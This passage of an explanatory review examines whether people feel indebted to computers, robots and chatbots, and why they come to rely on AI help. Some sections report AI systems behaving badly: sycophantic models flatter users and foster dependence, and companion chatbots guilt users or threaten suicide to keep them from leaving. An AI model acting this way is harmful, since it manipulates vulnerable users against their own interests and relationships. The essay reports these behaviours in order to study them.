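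The printed statistics also have problems. A *t* value compares the difference between two groups with the variation among the people in them. Fogg and Nass reported a *t* of 14.60 for the number of comparisons. With 19 people in each group, this would mean that individuals typically differed from their group's average by only about one comparison, which is hard to believe when everyone could stop at will. The significance levels are looser than the *t* values imply. For the number of correct answers, Fogg and Nass reported a *t* of 6.83 and a probability below one in a hundred that chance alone would produce such a result, but the probability for a *t* of that size is below one in a million. The tests across all four groups list 2 and 74 degrees of freedom, numbers that depend on how many groups and people a test compares. A two-by-two design with 76 people should give 1 and 72. The averages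 may still be right, but readers can't judge how precise they are.

Fifteen years later, Gerritsen, Gagnon and colleagues repeated parts of the experiment at the University of Utah (*I'd Like to Introduce You to My Desktop*, 2012). Students imagined that they had survived a plane crash in a desert and ranked seven items, including a torch and two bottles of vodka, by usefulness. The helpful computer appeared to search 647 database entries for 22 seconds and gave relevant advice, for example that a torch makes a good signal at night. The unhelpful one stopped after 89 entries and two seconds and gave trivia, for example that early torches were expensive novelties that sold poorly. Students with the helpful computer then scored 47 out of 50, and the others scored 13. The helpful computer therefore seemed to work harder as well as deliver more.

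Among the 54 students whose results Gerritsen and colleagues analysed, those with the helpful computer did not rank significantly more sets of colours for it than those with the unhelpful one. The number of favours varied widely, averaging 10.9 with a standard deviation of 11.5. The researchers expected agreeable people to be the most generous, as they tend to be with other people, but agreeable students did fewer favours for the helpful computer than disagreeable ones did.

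This counts against the original result but does not overturn it. Gerritsen and colleagues compared a helpful computer with an unhelpful one but never moved anyone to a second machine, so they did not repeat the comparison that produced 11.0 and 5.9. Their sample was small. They also excluded seven students who had done very large numbers of favours, though a strong wish to repay may be why those students did so many. They mention that in Fogg's original work, too, people did more for the helpful computer without explicitly reporting that they felt beholden to it. Even the positive result is therefore evidence that people repay a computer, but not that they feel indebted to it.

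Gerritsen and colleagues suggested that students who had grown up with computers no longer reacted to them as people did in 1997. Heyselaar (2023) came to a similar conclusion in *The CASA theory no longer applies to desktop computers*, after repeating an early experiment on social responses to computers and failing to find the effect. She proposed that the CASA ("computers are social actors") hypothesis might hold only for new kinds of technology. If so, people may be more inclined to respond socially to a talking chatbot than to a desktop computer, but that inclination could fade as chatbots become ordinary.

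People may also differ in which machine, or which company, they feel they should repay. Nass and Japanese colleagues found that American users favoured the particular computer that had helped them, while Japanese users would also return the favour to a second computer, but only if it was the same brand. The researchers connected this difference with a greater tendency in Japan to see individuals as members of groups. A chatbot's persona is separate from its provider, so a user who responds like the Americans in this experiment might feel loyal to one character, while one who responds like the Japanese might extend that loyalty to the company's other products.

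### Favours and gratitude toward robots

A robot with a face and a body offers more social cues than a grey box. In *Understanding reciprocity in human–robot interactions through completion of a pregiving favor*, Moberg, Downs and colleagues (2024) adapted Regan's raffle-ticket experiment for Pepper, a humanoid robot about as tall as a young child. Pepper did a favour for some of the 72 participants and later asked all of them to buy raffle tickets. Those who had received the favour were more likely to buy. The researchers also recorded activity in the muscles people use to smile and frown, to measure how pleasant participants found the interaction.

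This result is closer to the human baseline than the result of a colour-matching task, because participants gave up something to comply, but whom they were repaying is less clear. A robot has no use for the proceeds of a raffle, and a participant might buy a ticket to oblige whoever set it up. Regan could show that his students' purchases had little to do with liking. Without the same check, Pepper's favour could have worked by making participants like the robot more.

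Gratitude toward a robot can also make people more helpful to others. *Gratitude to robot promotes prosocial behavior* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies with 582 people in total. In the first, people who felt grateful to a robot were more helpful to that robot and to other robots that had not helped them. In the second, they were also more helpful to other people. In the third, a field experiment, help from a robot made people more willing to help that robot and people who had not helped them, but not other robots.

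Kindness toward bystanders looks more like gratitude than indebtedness, because helping a bystander does not repay the original helper. Xu and colleagues' findings on the helping robot itself fit either feeling. The inconsistent results for other robots suggest that it also matters whether people think of robots as a group, much as the Japanese users seem to have thought about brands.

People can feel grateful to a machine without a robot's body in front of them. TUN's *Why We Feel Grateful Toward AI and Nature* describes five online experiments with more than 2,000 people, which Yen-Ping Chang and colleagues published in May 2026. In one, some participants read that computers' minds were getting smarter and that computers might have free will, while others read a neutral description. The first group reported more gratitude toward computers, more trust in them and a stronger wish to protect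 them. Similar descriptions of the Amazon rainforest and the Kuroshio, an ocean current that moderates the climate of Japan and Taiwan, produced similar feelings.

Chang argued that people may feel grateful because they see good intentions in the world, not simply because they received a benefit. This agrees with the experiment about the colleague who volunteered to stay late. Benefits still mattered, since people who played a game with an AI program felt more grateful when it helped them win more often. But someone who feels grateful to an ocean current can hardly hope to return the favour. People who thought of the rainforest or the current in human terms said they were more willing to support conservation, which sounds like protecting something valuable rather than returning a favour.

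### When fairness to a machine costs money

Ranking colours takes a participant about a minute, whereas in economic games people have to choose between treating a partner fairly and keeping more money for themselves. Sandoval, Brandstetter and colleagues, in *Reciprocity in Human-Robot Interaction*, had 60 people play ten rounds of the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which both players do best together if they cooperate but each can gain by betraying the other. Half played against small humanoid robots and half against people. Each participant faced one opponent that copied their previous move and another that followed a random sequence.

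Sandoval and colleagues found that players cooperated with robots in 4.2 rounds out of ten and with people in 5.8. They measured about the same amount of reciprocation with both, 5.3 with robots and 5.1 with people, and concluded that the norm of reciprocity applied to robots too. But they counted a reciprocation whenever a player matched the opponent's last move, including when the player answered a betrayal with a betrayal. Players had nine chances to match in ten rounds, so someone who ignored a random opponent would match about four or five times by luck. On average, players matched the random opponents 4.7 times. The measure is therefore weak evidence that anyone was returning kindness.

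After each set of rounds, the players divided two New Zealand dollars with their opponent. They offered an equal split 53 times out of 60 to a person and 43 times out of 60 to a robot. They kept 80 per cent for themselves five times with a person and 15 times with a robot. Most people were still fair to the robot, even though it could not spend the money.

Karpus, Shirai and colleagues (2025), in *Human cooperation with artificial agents varies across countries*, used a game that is closer to returning a favour. The first player can either stop, in which case both players get 30 points, or trust the second player to choose what happens next. The second player can then give each of them 70 points or take 100 and leave the first with nothing. A second player who has been trusted knows they have already gained from a risk the first player took. Participants played for real money, some with another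 person and others with a simple AI agent, which the researchers had set to trust as often as human players did.

In the United States, 75 per cent of second players rewarded the trust of a human partner, but only 34 per cent rewarded the trust of an AI. Although 83 per cent predicted that the AI would cooperate, those who took the 100 points found it easier to exploit a machine than a person. Americans who had exploited the AI rated their guilt at an average of 0.7 on a scale from 0 to 6.

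The Japanese results were quite different. In Japan, 66 per cent of second players rewarded a person and 56 per cent rewarded an AI, a gap that could easily be due to chance. Those who exploited the AI rated their guilt at 2.5. Karpus and colleagues collected the Japanese data in 2021 and compared them with data from an earlier American experiment, so neither group had grown used to today's chatbots. Even so, it is hard to explain the American figures if people automatically repay machines, or the Japanese figures if they never do.

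Americans who kept the 100 points may have done so partly because they saw no sacrifice to repay. A person who trusts a stranger may go home with less money, while an AI agent loses nothing that matters to it. This explanation assumes that people feel indebted mainly because a giver made a sacrifice.

People also seem to think that machines are less entitled to help. In *Reputation-based reciprocity in human–bot and human–human networks*, Harrell and Traeger (2025) placed more than 2,000 people in rings of two people and two bots. Each member was told how many tokens the next member had given to someone else, and could then give that member up to ten. The bots matched the number they were told. In half of the rings, participants knew which members were bots, and in the other half they believed that everyone was human.

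Participants who knew about the bots gave about half a token less on average, although the bots followed the same rule in both kinds of ring. Harrell and Traeger attribute this to people's view that bots don't deserve help in the way humans do. In a second experiment with single decisions, people were less willing to give to a bot even if it had a record of helping humans. This concerns rewarding someone for helping others rather than repaying one's own benefactor. A user who would not reward a chatbot for helping strangers might still feel some obligation to one that had helped her through a bad night. But the result does show that a good record improves a machine's standing less than a person's.

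### What changes with language models

Modern chatbots hold conversations far better than the computers of 1997 or the agents in these games, so the older results may not apply to them. In *Proactive AI Adoption can be Threatening*, Harari and Amir (2025) asked 761 working adults in the United States to imagine preparing a client presentation with help from either ChatGPT or a colleague named Taylor. In some versions the participant asked for help, and in others it came unasked. Participants rated how much the helper made them doubt their competence, which the researchers called self-threat.

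When people had asked for help, they found ChatGPT's more threatening than Taylor's, with average ratings of 2.37 and 1.83, and were less willing to accept it. When the help arrived unasked, there was no significant difference between the two. Harari and Amir think that norms of reciprocity usually make it easier to ask a colleague for help, but that these norms apply unevenly to AI. Someone who asks Taylor for ideas today can remain an equal by reviewing Taylor's slides next week, but has no comparable way to repay ChatGPT.

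That is a plausible reading, but the experiment did not measure reciprocity or indebtedness. Participants might have felt threatened because asking ChatGPT seemed like cheating, or because it reminded them that software could do part of their job. A second experiment with 571 people confirmed that unrequested help from an AI felt more threatening than requested help, but it included no human helper. Other researchers asked about indebtedness directly and found that people felt less indebted to AI than to colleagues, which may be part of AI's appeal.

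Gu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Why sycophantic LLMs may imperil interactive norms between humans*, argue that the spread of language models has weakened the case that people treat computers as social actors. Users have learned to give direct commands and leave out the politeness they would show a person, since the chatbot complies either way. In the clearest experiment they describe, Tey and colleagues had everyone work with GPT-4, but some participants believed it was an AI and others believed it was a person called Alex. Those who thought it was an AI were more demanding and showed less positive feeling. Afterwards they also judged an unrelated person's work more harshly, although the difference was small.

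Everyone worked with the same model, so the label alone must have changed how people behaved. People who bark orders at a helper do not seem to feel much in its debt, although someone can be rude and still feel indebted. Gu and colleagues mainly worry that such habits will spread to how people treat each other, and they do not claim to have measured whether users would do a chatbot a favour.

The purpose of the conversation may matter as much as the label. Xie (2025), in *Will you help AI?*, surveyed 1,134 undergraduates in eastern China at two points in time about how often they used chatbots and how willing they were to help AI. Students who used chatbots more for companionship were more willing to help, while those who used them more for information were less willing. But among the information seekers, those who found the chatbot responsive tended to be more willing. Xie treats the companionship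 result as a form of reciprocity.

If users were simply repaying help, we would expect frequent information seekers to be more willing to help an AI too, since they had presumably received a lot of help. Their lower willingness better fits commodity exchange, or the attitude people have to a reference book. The students who sought companionship may have been repaying emotional support, or they may have grown fond of the chatbot. Students who were already inclined to be kind to machines may also have been more likely to seek their company. A survey cannot separate these explanations, and saying that one would help an AI takes no effort.

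People will also support a chatbot that has made mistakes. Li, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring the Effects of Chatbot Anthropomorphism and Human Empathy*, had 244 people label images with a chatbot's help. It labelled the first 12 images correctly and the last eight incorrectly, then apologised and explained itself. Some participants saw a chatbot with a human identity, emotional language or emoticons, and others saw a plainer version. The human-like features led participants to offer it more emotional support. A human identity and emotional language also made them more willing to help it with its task, partly by increasing their empathy.

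Every version of the chatbot had given the same amount of help, so differences in debt cannot explain why people were kinder to some versions than to others. Participants gave empathy and the chatbot's human-like character as their reasons. Li and colleagues show that people can be kind to a chatbot because it seems to be struggling, which is closer to a duty of care than to repayment. Companion apps that send users pleading messages may draw on the same response. To find evidence of indebtedness, an experimenter has to vary the amount of help while keeping the chatbot's apparent need the same.

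### How far a small favour goes

In the experiments that do find repayment, people did only small favours for the machine. In the 1997 experiment, people who stayed at the computer that had helped them worked for it about 44 seconds longer than those who moved to another computer, and they did so minutes after receiving its help. People whom Pepper had helped bought raffle tickets. These exchanges resemble the one in Regan's soft drink experiment, and suggest that some people will do a small favour for a machine soon after it has helped them. Others, such as the students in Utah and most of the Americans in the trust game, did not repay a helpful machine in this way.

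The researchers also had to give the machine a task that people could help with. Fogg and Nass gave their computer a palette to finish, and Moberg and colleagues gave Pepper tickets to sell. In ordinary use, a chatbot that has just explained a tax letter usually has no such task. If people repay a machine only when it requests something, how much they give back will depend heavily on what its provider programs it to request.

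Over months, repeated help might add to a sense of obligation, as favours between neighbours can, or people might get used to it, as the library workers got used to their higher pay within a morning. To find out, researchers could give people chatbots that differed in how much they helped, then have each chatbot ask for the same small favour several weeks later. They would need to measure indebtedness and gratitude separately and have some participants receive the request from a different but identical chatbot, as Fogg and Nass did. They would also need to test whether people who felt indebted found it harder to stop using the chatbot. The inference from a minute of colour matching to lasting dependence currently rests on an analogy with human relationships, and in the human experiment that tracked repayment over a working day, the repayment had stopped by the afternoon.

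## Do people rely on AI help because it leaves no debt?

People repay machines only in small favours, if at all, so they probably don't keep coming back to a chatbot out of a wish to repay it. They might come back because its help leaves no debt. Owing a favour is uncomfortable, and a chatbot spares people that discomfort. On this view, people come to rely on chatbots and ask less of each other because they want to avoid owing favours.

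### What it costs to ask a person

Asking a colleague for help has several social drawbacks. *Understanding Social Costs in Online Question Asking* (Ma, Yu and colleagues, 2019) lists admitting incompetence, admitting dependence on others, feeling indebted and losing control over the problem. People who admit ignorance or need lose face, meaning standing in the eyes of others.

Asking for help can make a person lose face without leaving them indebted, or the reverse. A pupil who pays a maths tutor owes him nothing after the lesson, but she still has to show him that she can't do fractions. A man who borrows his neighbour's drill every spring has nothing to be embarrassed about, yet he may feel it is his turn to do something for her.

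Psychologists have found that the prospect of owing someone puts people off asking for help. In a 1971 experiment by Martin Greenberg and Solomon Shapiro, people were less willing to ask for help they needed if they did not expect to be able to return it.

A chatbot removes most of these burdens. Its provider may be able to read the conversation, but the user's colleagues usually can't. Users can ignore its advice without explaining why, or ask for ten versions of a letter and send none of them. Nobody will later ask them for a favour in return.

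Avoiding a debt matters most when a question is too trivial to be worth a favour or too embarrassing to put to anyone. The user who liked being able to ask "But why?" for twelve hours a day used a chatbot for the first kind, and the manager who hid his ignorance from his colleagues used one for the second. When people take only such questions to chatbots, it does little harm to their relationships, but many also take questions they used to ask each other. In a global survey reported in FM magazine's *Employees increasingly consult AI, not coworkers*, 74 per cent of regular AI users said they now asked a chatbot things they would previously have asked a colleague.

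### Do people feel less indebted to AI?

The most direct evidence comes from Jiajing Zhai and Jiayu Gina Qu's *From "cost of asking" to "fit of asking"*, a paper for the January 2027 issue of *Computers in Human Behavior*. According to the summary in *AI-Induced Social Erosion* (Chow, Deng and colleagues, 2026), employees who sought help from AI felt less indebted and more autonomous than those who asked colleagues, and this led them to seek more help from AI in future.

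That is the sequence the no-debt explanation requires, but indebtedness and autonomy changed together. An employee who goes back to the chatbot may be relieved to owe nobody, or she may just like doing the job her own way.

Harari and Amir found that people felt more threatened by help they had requested from ChatGPT than by help they had requested from a colleague, which seems to point the other way. Both results could be right, since someone may feel that using a machine reflects badly on her ability and still be glad that she owes it nothing. If so, avoiding debt will make people prefer AI only when the relief of owing nothing outweighs the threat.

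Other experiments concern the fear of losing face. In *Judged by Humans, Comforted by Machines*, Raveendhran and Foulk (2026) asked 600 employed Americans to imagine working in a university bookshop and arriving half an hour late because of roadworks. Participants heard a recording of their supervisor being rude to them, wrote about how it made them feel, and then heard a message of support. Everyone heard the same message, but half believed it came from a co-worker and half believed it came from an AI. On a scale from 1 to 5, fear of being judged by the helper averaged 3.45 with the co-worker and 3.00 with the AI. Participants in the AI group were also less anxious.

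A second experiment, with 1,099 people, added a stranger who worked for a support hotline. Fear of judgement averaged 3.21 with the co-worker, 3.12 with the stranger and 2.80 with the AI, and the difference between the two humans could easily be due to chance. Callers have little reason to feel indebted to a hotline worker, who is doing a job and will never ask them for a favour. If they fear a hotline worker's judgement about as much as a co-worker's, some of AI's appeal must come from avoiding judgement, and that part would remain even if human help never created a debt.

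Because the recordings were identical, better support from the AI can't explain the difference. Raveendhran and Foulk ran both experiments in 2021, before most people had used a modern chatbot, but they found the same difference in 2023, when 448 people discussed real unpleasant encounters with a live human or AI helper. They measured feelings just after the support arrived, too soon to show whether anyone came to rely on it.

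### Fewer questions for colleagues

If people turn to AI to avoid the downsides of asking each other for help, they should ask each other less when they have it. Chow and colleagues tested this with 248 American office workers, who imagined preparing part of a presentation due the same day. Each worker read up to ten of 36 short scenarios. In most, the worker used an AI tool, and in one or two, the worker did the task alone. Participants then rated how much they would value, seek and use a particular colleague's feedback, producing 2,444 sets of ratings.

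On a five-point scale, intentions to seek help were 0.24 points lower on average when the scenario included AI. A separate score for feeling connected to the colleague was 0.25 points lower. Both differences are modest. In the researchers' pilot data, ratings typically varied by 0.73 points for reasons their model did not capture, and a drop of 0.24 is about a third of that. The size of the drop depended on the task.

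| Task | Drop in intention to seek help when using AI | Clear of chance? |
|---|---|---|
| Thinking up new products | 0.41 | Yes |
| Improving a draft | 0.26 | Yes |
| Checking one's view of a past project | 0.17 | No |
| Looking up competitors' products | 0.12 | No |

This pattern does not fit the no-debt explanation very well. Admitting doubts about one's judgement is more exposing than asking for product ideas, so people who wanted to save face should have replaced their colleagues with AI most readily when they had doubts. Instead they did so when thinking up products, and one participant explained that AI would produce better ideas than co-workers. Another would still have valued a colleague's help but would "need it less". Similarly, in a survey of service employees in China by Zixuan Yu and colleagues, those who worked more closely with AI sought less help from others, apparently because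 they felt they already had what they needed to do the job.

The social burden of asking a colleague for help did seem to matter to people who had already used AI. Their intention to ask was 0.31 points higher when the AI conversation took place in a workspace colleagues could see than when it was private. Participants said a visible conversation proved they had already tried and meant they would not have to explain the problem from scratch. Asking after a private conversation felt like more of an imposition on the colleague's time, apparently because it was a bigger favour.

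Chow and colleagues measured intentions, which may differ from behaviour. A worker who says she would manage without Sam's feedback may still ask for it if the presentation is going badly. The researchers also recruited only people who used AI at least a few times a week and did not distrust it, and they did not test why intentions fell. Asking for less help with one presentation is also very different from finding a chatbot hard to give up.

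When people explain why they use AI, they tend to give practical reasons. HR Reporter's *Why ask a colleague when you can ask Claude?* describes a software vendor's survey of 1,068 people, whose reasons for asking AI first included speed (57 per cent), convenience (44 per cent) and better answers (44 per cent). Avoiding debt may still matter, because few people would tick a box to say that they dislike owing favours, and some may not have noticed that they do. But wanting a quick answer is reason enough to use a chatbot, whether or not colleagues expect anything in return for their help.

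### Sparing other people

Social concerns are more prominent when people need comfort. *I Just Don't Want to Be a Burden* (Varadarajan, Fishbein and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 202 American adults who had experienced recent mental health problems and had used a chatbot for emotional support. Participants selected from a list every reason they had turned to AI instead of a person. The most common was not wanting to burden or worry someone else (62.4 per cent), followed by fear of being judged or misunderstood (53.0 per cent). Fewer said they could not afford professional help (30.7 per cent) or could not get it soon enough (29.2 per cent).

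Having nobody to confide in does not fully explain these answers. Only 40.1 per cent said they had nobody they trusted to talk to. Even if all of them also mentioned being a burden, more than a fifth of the sample must have mentioned it without saying they had nobody to talk to. Most participants were also in therapy, taking psychiatric medication or both.

Not wanting to be a burden is slightly different from not wanting to be in debt. A mother who hides her panic attacks from her daughter may be thinking of her daughter's sleep, not of having to repay her. But people feel more indebted when a helper gives up more for them, so someone who expects to exhaust a friend probably also expects to owe that friend a good deal. One participant explicitly connected the two, describing a need to offer "usefulness as payment for their emotional support". This participant was drawn to a chatbot because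 they didn't have to give it anything in return.

The list contained more interpersonal reasons than practical ones, which probably made the interpersonal reasons look more important as a group. When participants had to choose their single most important reason, burden still came first, but only 17.8 per cent chose it.

Varadarajan and colleagues suggest how a wish to spare others could lead people to rely on chatbots. Someone who always takes her distress to a chatbot never finds out whether her friends would have minded hearing about it. Xuan Zhao and Nicholas Epley, whom they cite, found in experiments that people underestimate how willing others are to help and overestimate how inconvenient helping is for them. A chatbot could therefore bring relief each time without correcting a mistaken fear of being a burden.

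The survey did not test this, and individual accounts differ. One participant found it hard to stop using AI and linked this to having pushed people away for fear of burdening them. Another used AI to calm down from panic attacks but had not given up human support. Only about a fifth of participants scored at or above the midpoint on reliance. Because each participant answered only once, the survey cannot show whether AI had displaced their friends or filled an existing gap.

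### How small debts keep people in touch

Avoiding debt may explain why someone prefers a chatbot today, but it explains dependence only if it also makes the chatbot harder to give up. It might do this by weakening ties with people who could help instead. An unreturned favour helps keep people in touch, as it does for Graeber's neighbours. Gouldner argued that people who are owed a favour have a reason to stay on good terms until it is returned, and so do people who owe one, because nobody will help them again if they disappear.

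Ines, an imaginary new employee in an insurance company's claims department, doesn't know in her first week which form to use for a flooded basement. Paul, at the next desk, could tell her in three minutes. If she asks him, she looks a little foolish and owes him a small favour. Two weeks later he asks her to check some figures before a meeting, and she stays to hear him complain about the manager. By winter, either of them could ask the other for help that takes an afternoon.

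Suppose instead that Ines asks a chatbot. She gets the right form in ten seconds, and Paul doesn't have to spend three minutes helping her. She does the same with later questions, and each time it is a sensible choice. But Paul doesn't like to impose on someone who never asks him for anything, so he asks somebody else to check his figures.

In March, Ines gets a claim that depends on why the company once made an exception for a client. Nobody wrote the reason down, but Paul was there. She has never asked him for anything, and this would be a large favour to ask of someone she hardly knows. She asks the chatbot instead, gets a plausible general answer and uses it.

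The chatbot has not improved since Ines's first week, but she depends on it more because the alternative has become more burdensome. She has never felt that she owed the chatbot anything. The answer she uses may also be wrong, a risk to her and the company that played no part in her earlier decisions.

Evidence supports some parts of this story. In *AI changes how rookies seek help and adjust at work*, Zhao describes a survey of more than 400 people who had been in their jobs for less than six months. Those who were most anxious not to look incompetent tended to ask AI, while those who wanted to stand out as competent tended to ask colleagues. Asking AI helped newcomers finish their work faster, and asking colleagues helped them feel that they belonged. Ines could therefore do well at her tasks without feeling that she belongs in the office.

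*The Paradox of Help in the AI Age* (Fisher, 2025) argues that asking AI for help could shrink people's networks, starting with acquaintances. Close friends have many reasons to talk, but a small question may be the only reason two acquaintances have. If Fisher is right, Ines would lose touch with Paul long before her sister. Ines might not notice, because she would still be in touch with the people closest to her.

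Other evidence suggests that people may make up for the lost contact. Tang, Koopman and colleagues (2023), in *No Person Is an Island*, found that employees who worked with AI more often were lonelier, but also felt a greater need for company and helped their colleagues more. After quiet days at her screen, Ines might offer to check Paul's figures, starting an exchange of favours by giving help rather than asking for it. Zhao notes that newcomers who consult AI first may have more productive conversations with colleagues afterwards. In the survey by Varadarajan and colleagues, people whose chatbots had suggested talking to a friend or relative were more likely to have contacted someone they trusted. Researchers would need to follow the same people for years to establish whether avoiding favours makes people lose touch with colleagues, and whether this makes them dependent on AI.

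### Flattery, familiarity and habit

People may also come to depend on a chatbot for reasons unrelated to debt, such as sycophancy, the tendency of a model to flatter users or agree with them too readily. In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (2026), Myra Cheng and colleagues found that 11 language models endorsed users' actions 49 per cent more often than human advisers did. In experiments with 2,405 people, a single exchange with a sycophantic model about a personal conflict left participants more convinced that they had been right and less willing to make amends. They nevertheless trusted the sycophantic model more and were more inclined to use it again.

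Flattery could also damage a user's other sources of help. A man whose chatbot assures him that his brother started the quarrel may not apologise, and then can't turn to his brother for help. Lujain Ibrahim and colleagues reported in 2026 that sycophantic AI made dealing with people feel more effortful and less satisfying over time. Like Ines, someone in this position ends up with fewer people to ask, but the reason is that people disappoint him, not that he wants to avoid owing them anything.

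A chatbot that remembers its user might be harder to leave than one that doesn't. In *Tailored to you*, Akbulut, Breuch and their Google DeepMind colleagues (2026) had 992 people talk to a language model about relationships for 15 to 20 minutes a day over five days. The model used summaries of earlier conversations for one group, a profile based on a questionnaire for another, and no personal information for a third. Users' views of how competent and useful the AI was, and how close they felt to it, changed mainly because they kept talking to it. Personalisation made less difference to these views, but it did affect how people sought advice and shared information.

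Familiarity alone may therefore produce much of the effect that people attribute to memory. But every group talked to an AI, so some of the changes could come from the daily routine of taking part in a study. Five days is also too short to show whether people would find it hard to stop.

Hannah Rose Kirk and colleagues followed people for longer in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (2025). In randomised trials with 3,532 people, they adjusted a model's internal workings to make it more or less relationship-seeking. Over four weeks, people enjoyed the conversations less and less, but showed more signs of attachment and more interest in future AI companionship. A moderately relationship-seeking model produced the most attachment. A month of use had no discernible benefit for participants' emotional or social health.

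People in these trials wanted more of something they were enjoying less, which resembles dependence more closely than anything in the studies of office workers. Avoiding debt does not explain the differences between the groups, because every version of the model was equally free of obligations. The trials also give no particular support to the idea that people were repaying the model, because they varied how it behaved toward people and not how much it helped them. A warmer model might still seem to give more, so people could have felt more indebted as they grew more attached. Akbulut and colleagues report that Kirk's team also varied whether the model could draw on earlier conversations, which did not affect how much people enjoyed it but did make them see AI more as a friend than as a tool.

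How much people use a chatbot may matter more than its style. *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (2025) reports on a four-week trial by researchers at the MIT Media Lab and OpenAI, in which 981 people exchanged more than 300,000 messages with ChatGPT. The researchers randomly assigned participants to text, a neutral voice or a more engaging voice, and to personal, non-personal or open-ended conversations. Whichever version they had, people who used the chatbot more each day ended up lonelier, more emotionally dependent on it and less sociable with others.

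The researchers assigned the voice and the topic but not the amount of use, so some participants may have talked more because they were already becoming lonely. "Heavy" is also relative, since average use was only a little over five minutes a day. Among heavy users, non-personal conversations were associated with greater dependence, so people do not seem to need anything as gift-like as affection or comfort to become dependent.

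Habit and convenience are the most ordinary explanations for relying on AI help. A programmer who opens a chatbot every time an error message appears may eventually do so before reading it. Habit can keep her using a product after a better one comes along, whereas someone who chose a chatbot for its speed will leave it for a faster one. Convenience alone is therefore a poor explanation for dependence on a particular chatbot, but it could make people dependent on chatbots in general if they stop practising a skill or forget whom to ask.

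### How to tell the explanations apart

All of these explanations predict that people will use chatbots a lot, so usage figures cannot distinguish them. Their predictions differ on who will rely on chatbots most, what will happen when users pay, and what would weaken their reliance.

| Explanation | Who should rely on it most | Effect of paying | What should weaken reliance |
|---|---|---|---|
| People feel they owe the chatbot | Those it has helped most | Less reliance, because payment settles the debt | A chance to repay in full |
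| People like owing it nothing | Those who most dislike owing favours | Little change | Human help that creates no debt |
| Flattery | Those who most want approval | No change | More critical answers |
| Familiarity | Those who have talked to it longest | No change | A sudden change of character |
| Habit | Those who use it at the same point in a routine | No change | A new routine or device |
| Convenience | Those with the least time | Less use if the price is high | An equally good and faster rival |

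The clearest contrast is between paying and non-paying users. A subscription turns free help into commodity exchange, so subscribers should feel less indebted than people who get the same help for nothing. If people keep using a chatbot because they feel indebted to it, paying should weaken their attachment. If they rely on it because they owe it nothing, paying should make little difference, or perhaps make them more comfortable asking for a lot.

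Comparing subscribers with free users would not settle the question, because people tend to subscribe when they already use a chatbot heavily. A fairer test would sell the same subscription to everyone and then unexpectedly refund half of them. Everyone would have been willing to pay, but only the refunded half would have received the service as a gift. Hours of use could still be a misleading measure, because people who paid might use the chatbot more to get their money's worth. In a 1985 study of theatre season tickets, Hal Arkes and Catherine Blumer found that people who had paid full price went to more plays in the first half of the season than people who had received a surprise discount. Researchers would need to ask both groups how indebted they felt and then see how hard they found it to stop using the chatbot.

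To separate debt from face, researchers could let people choose between a chatbot and a human adviser who answers just as quickly, does not know who they are and has already been paid. Asking this adviser would create almost no debt and pose little risk to their reputation. If people were as happy to ask the adviser as the chatbot, the wish to avoid debt and loss of face would explain much of AI's appeal. If they still preferred the chatbot, they would either like something else about the chatbot or fear being judged even by someone who cannot identify them, as the results with the hotline worker suggest they might.

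Another test would be to have the chatbot mention how much effort an answer took, which should make users who feel indebted stay and those who came to avoid obligations leave. Some companion apps go further and ask users for reassurance or care, which should put people off if they chose a machine because it would never need anything from them.

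## How do companion chatbots make users feel responsible for them?

Many characters on companion apps behave as if they had needs. They say they are lonely, ask whether the user really loves them, or protest when the user logs off. Most users know they are talking to software, and some feel responsible for it anyway.

People have felt responsible for much simpler machines. The Tamagotchi, a keyring toy that Bandai launched in 1996, showed a creature that fell ill and died if its owner forgot to feed it. It did nothing useful in return, yet children took it to school or left it with their parents to mind. When users feel bad about neglecting a companion chatbot, the feeling is harder to interpret because the chatbot does help them. They may be responding to its apparent needs, to the help it has given them, or to both.

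In *Too Human and Not Human Enough*, first published in 2022, Linnea Laestadius and colleagues analysed 582 posts about mental health from a Replika forum, written between 2017 and 2021, before ChatGPT existed. Some users had become emotionally dependent on the app in a way that differed from ordinary overuse of technology. They felt that Replika had its own needs and emotions and that they had to attend to them. Because the researchers chose posts about mental health, they could not say how common this was among Replika's users.

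For *Social-Oriented Communication with AI Companions* (2025), Bayor, Weinert and colleagues asked 36 Replika users, mostly men in their twenties, what they gained from the app and what they gave to it. Some tried to keep their Replika happy, for example by checking on it often. The interviews drew on social exchange theory, which assumes that each partner in a relationship expects something back, so users had a good opportunity to mention a debt. The researchers sorted the answers into seven kinds of cost, including money, time, emotional involvement and loss of privacy, but none was a feeling of owing Replika something.

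### Companions that ask for love and reassurance

For *Breaking Up is Hard to Do*, researchers at the University of Washington interviewed 16 people who had dated an AI companion, nearly all between the ages of 18 and 25. Thirteen also shared excerpts from their chats. One student told his companion, a ChatGPT persona, that he was tired of studying, and asked how it was. It replied that his remark had made it wonder whether he would stop talking to it once he got busy or his life improved. He immediately turned from his own tiredness to ask what was worrying it.

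The woman whose companion kept asking her to prove her love had a theory about why. She suspected that its unprompted messages were partly the platform's way of getting her to chat. But she also reasoned that the companion experienced time almost entirely through their conversations, so it might need company more than she did and might feel alive only when she was there. She felt sorry for it even though she had noticed the commercial motive.

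Another woman's companion came home with imaginary earrings, shoes and other little presents. A third participant's companion prepared surprises for her birthday and their anniversary. These are the most literal gifts in any of the research on companion chatbots, but the researchers don't report that either woman felt she should give something back. They discuss the presents as a way of making the relationship seem real. An imaginary pair of earrings requires no sacrifice from the giver, and people tend to feel indebted for what a giver has given up.

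The woman who received the earrings later tried to end the relationship, and her companion threatened to kill itself if she left. She said this scared her a lot, even though she knew it was not a real person, and that she was now afraid to try another AI relationship. One participant decided to delete Replika after an exam because she no longer needed its support, but the goodbye conversation, though milder, made her wonder whether she should.

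The researchers conclude that companies design companions to keep users. The interviews and chats show what the companions wrote and how people reacted, but they are weaker evidence of design, since a user cannot see why a chatbot produced a particular sentence. The study also cannot show how often companions behave like this, because it had 16 participants, some of whom had already posted publicly about their relationships.

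*A Responsive Present, a Shared Past, a Social Other*, a study of teenagers' overreliance on chatbots, analysed 3,930 Reddit posts that a language model had classified as likely to come from teenagers, and paraphrased the accounts to protect the writers. One writer knew the chatbot was not real but felt guilty about pursuing someone at school because it seemed to hurt the chatbot. Another said that a character acted upset whenever the user mentioned going away for a while. But the same kind of product appealed to a third writer, who valued a chatbot as a therapist, friend and partner that never asked for anything in return.

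The researchers placed 1,730 of the posts in a group that covered guilt, stigma, trouble at school, excessive screen time and loss of control. That count does not separate writers who felt guilty toward a chatbot from those who felt guilty about the hours they had spent with one.

### How common are the signs of overreliance?

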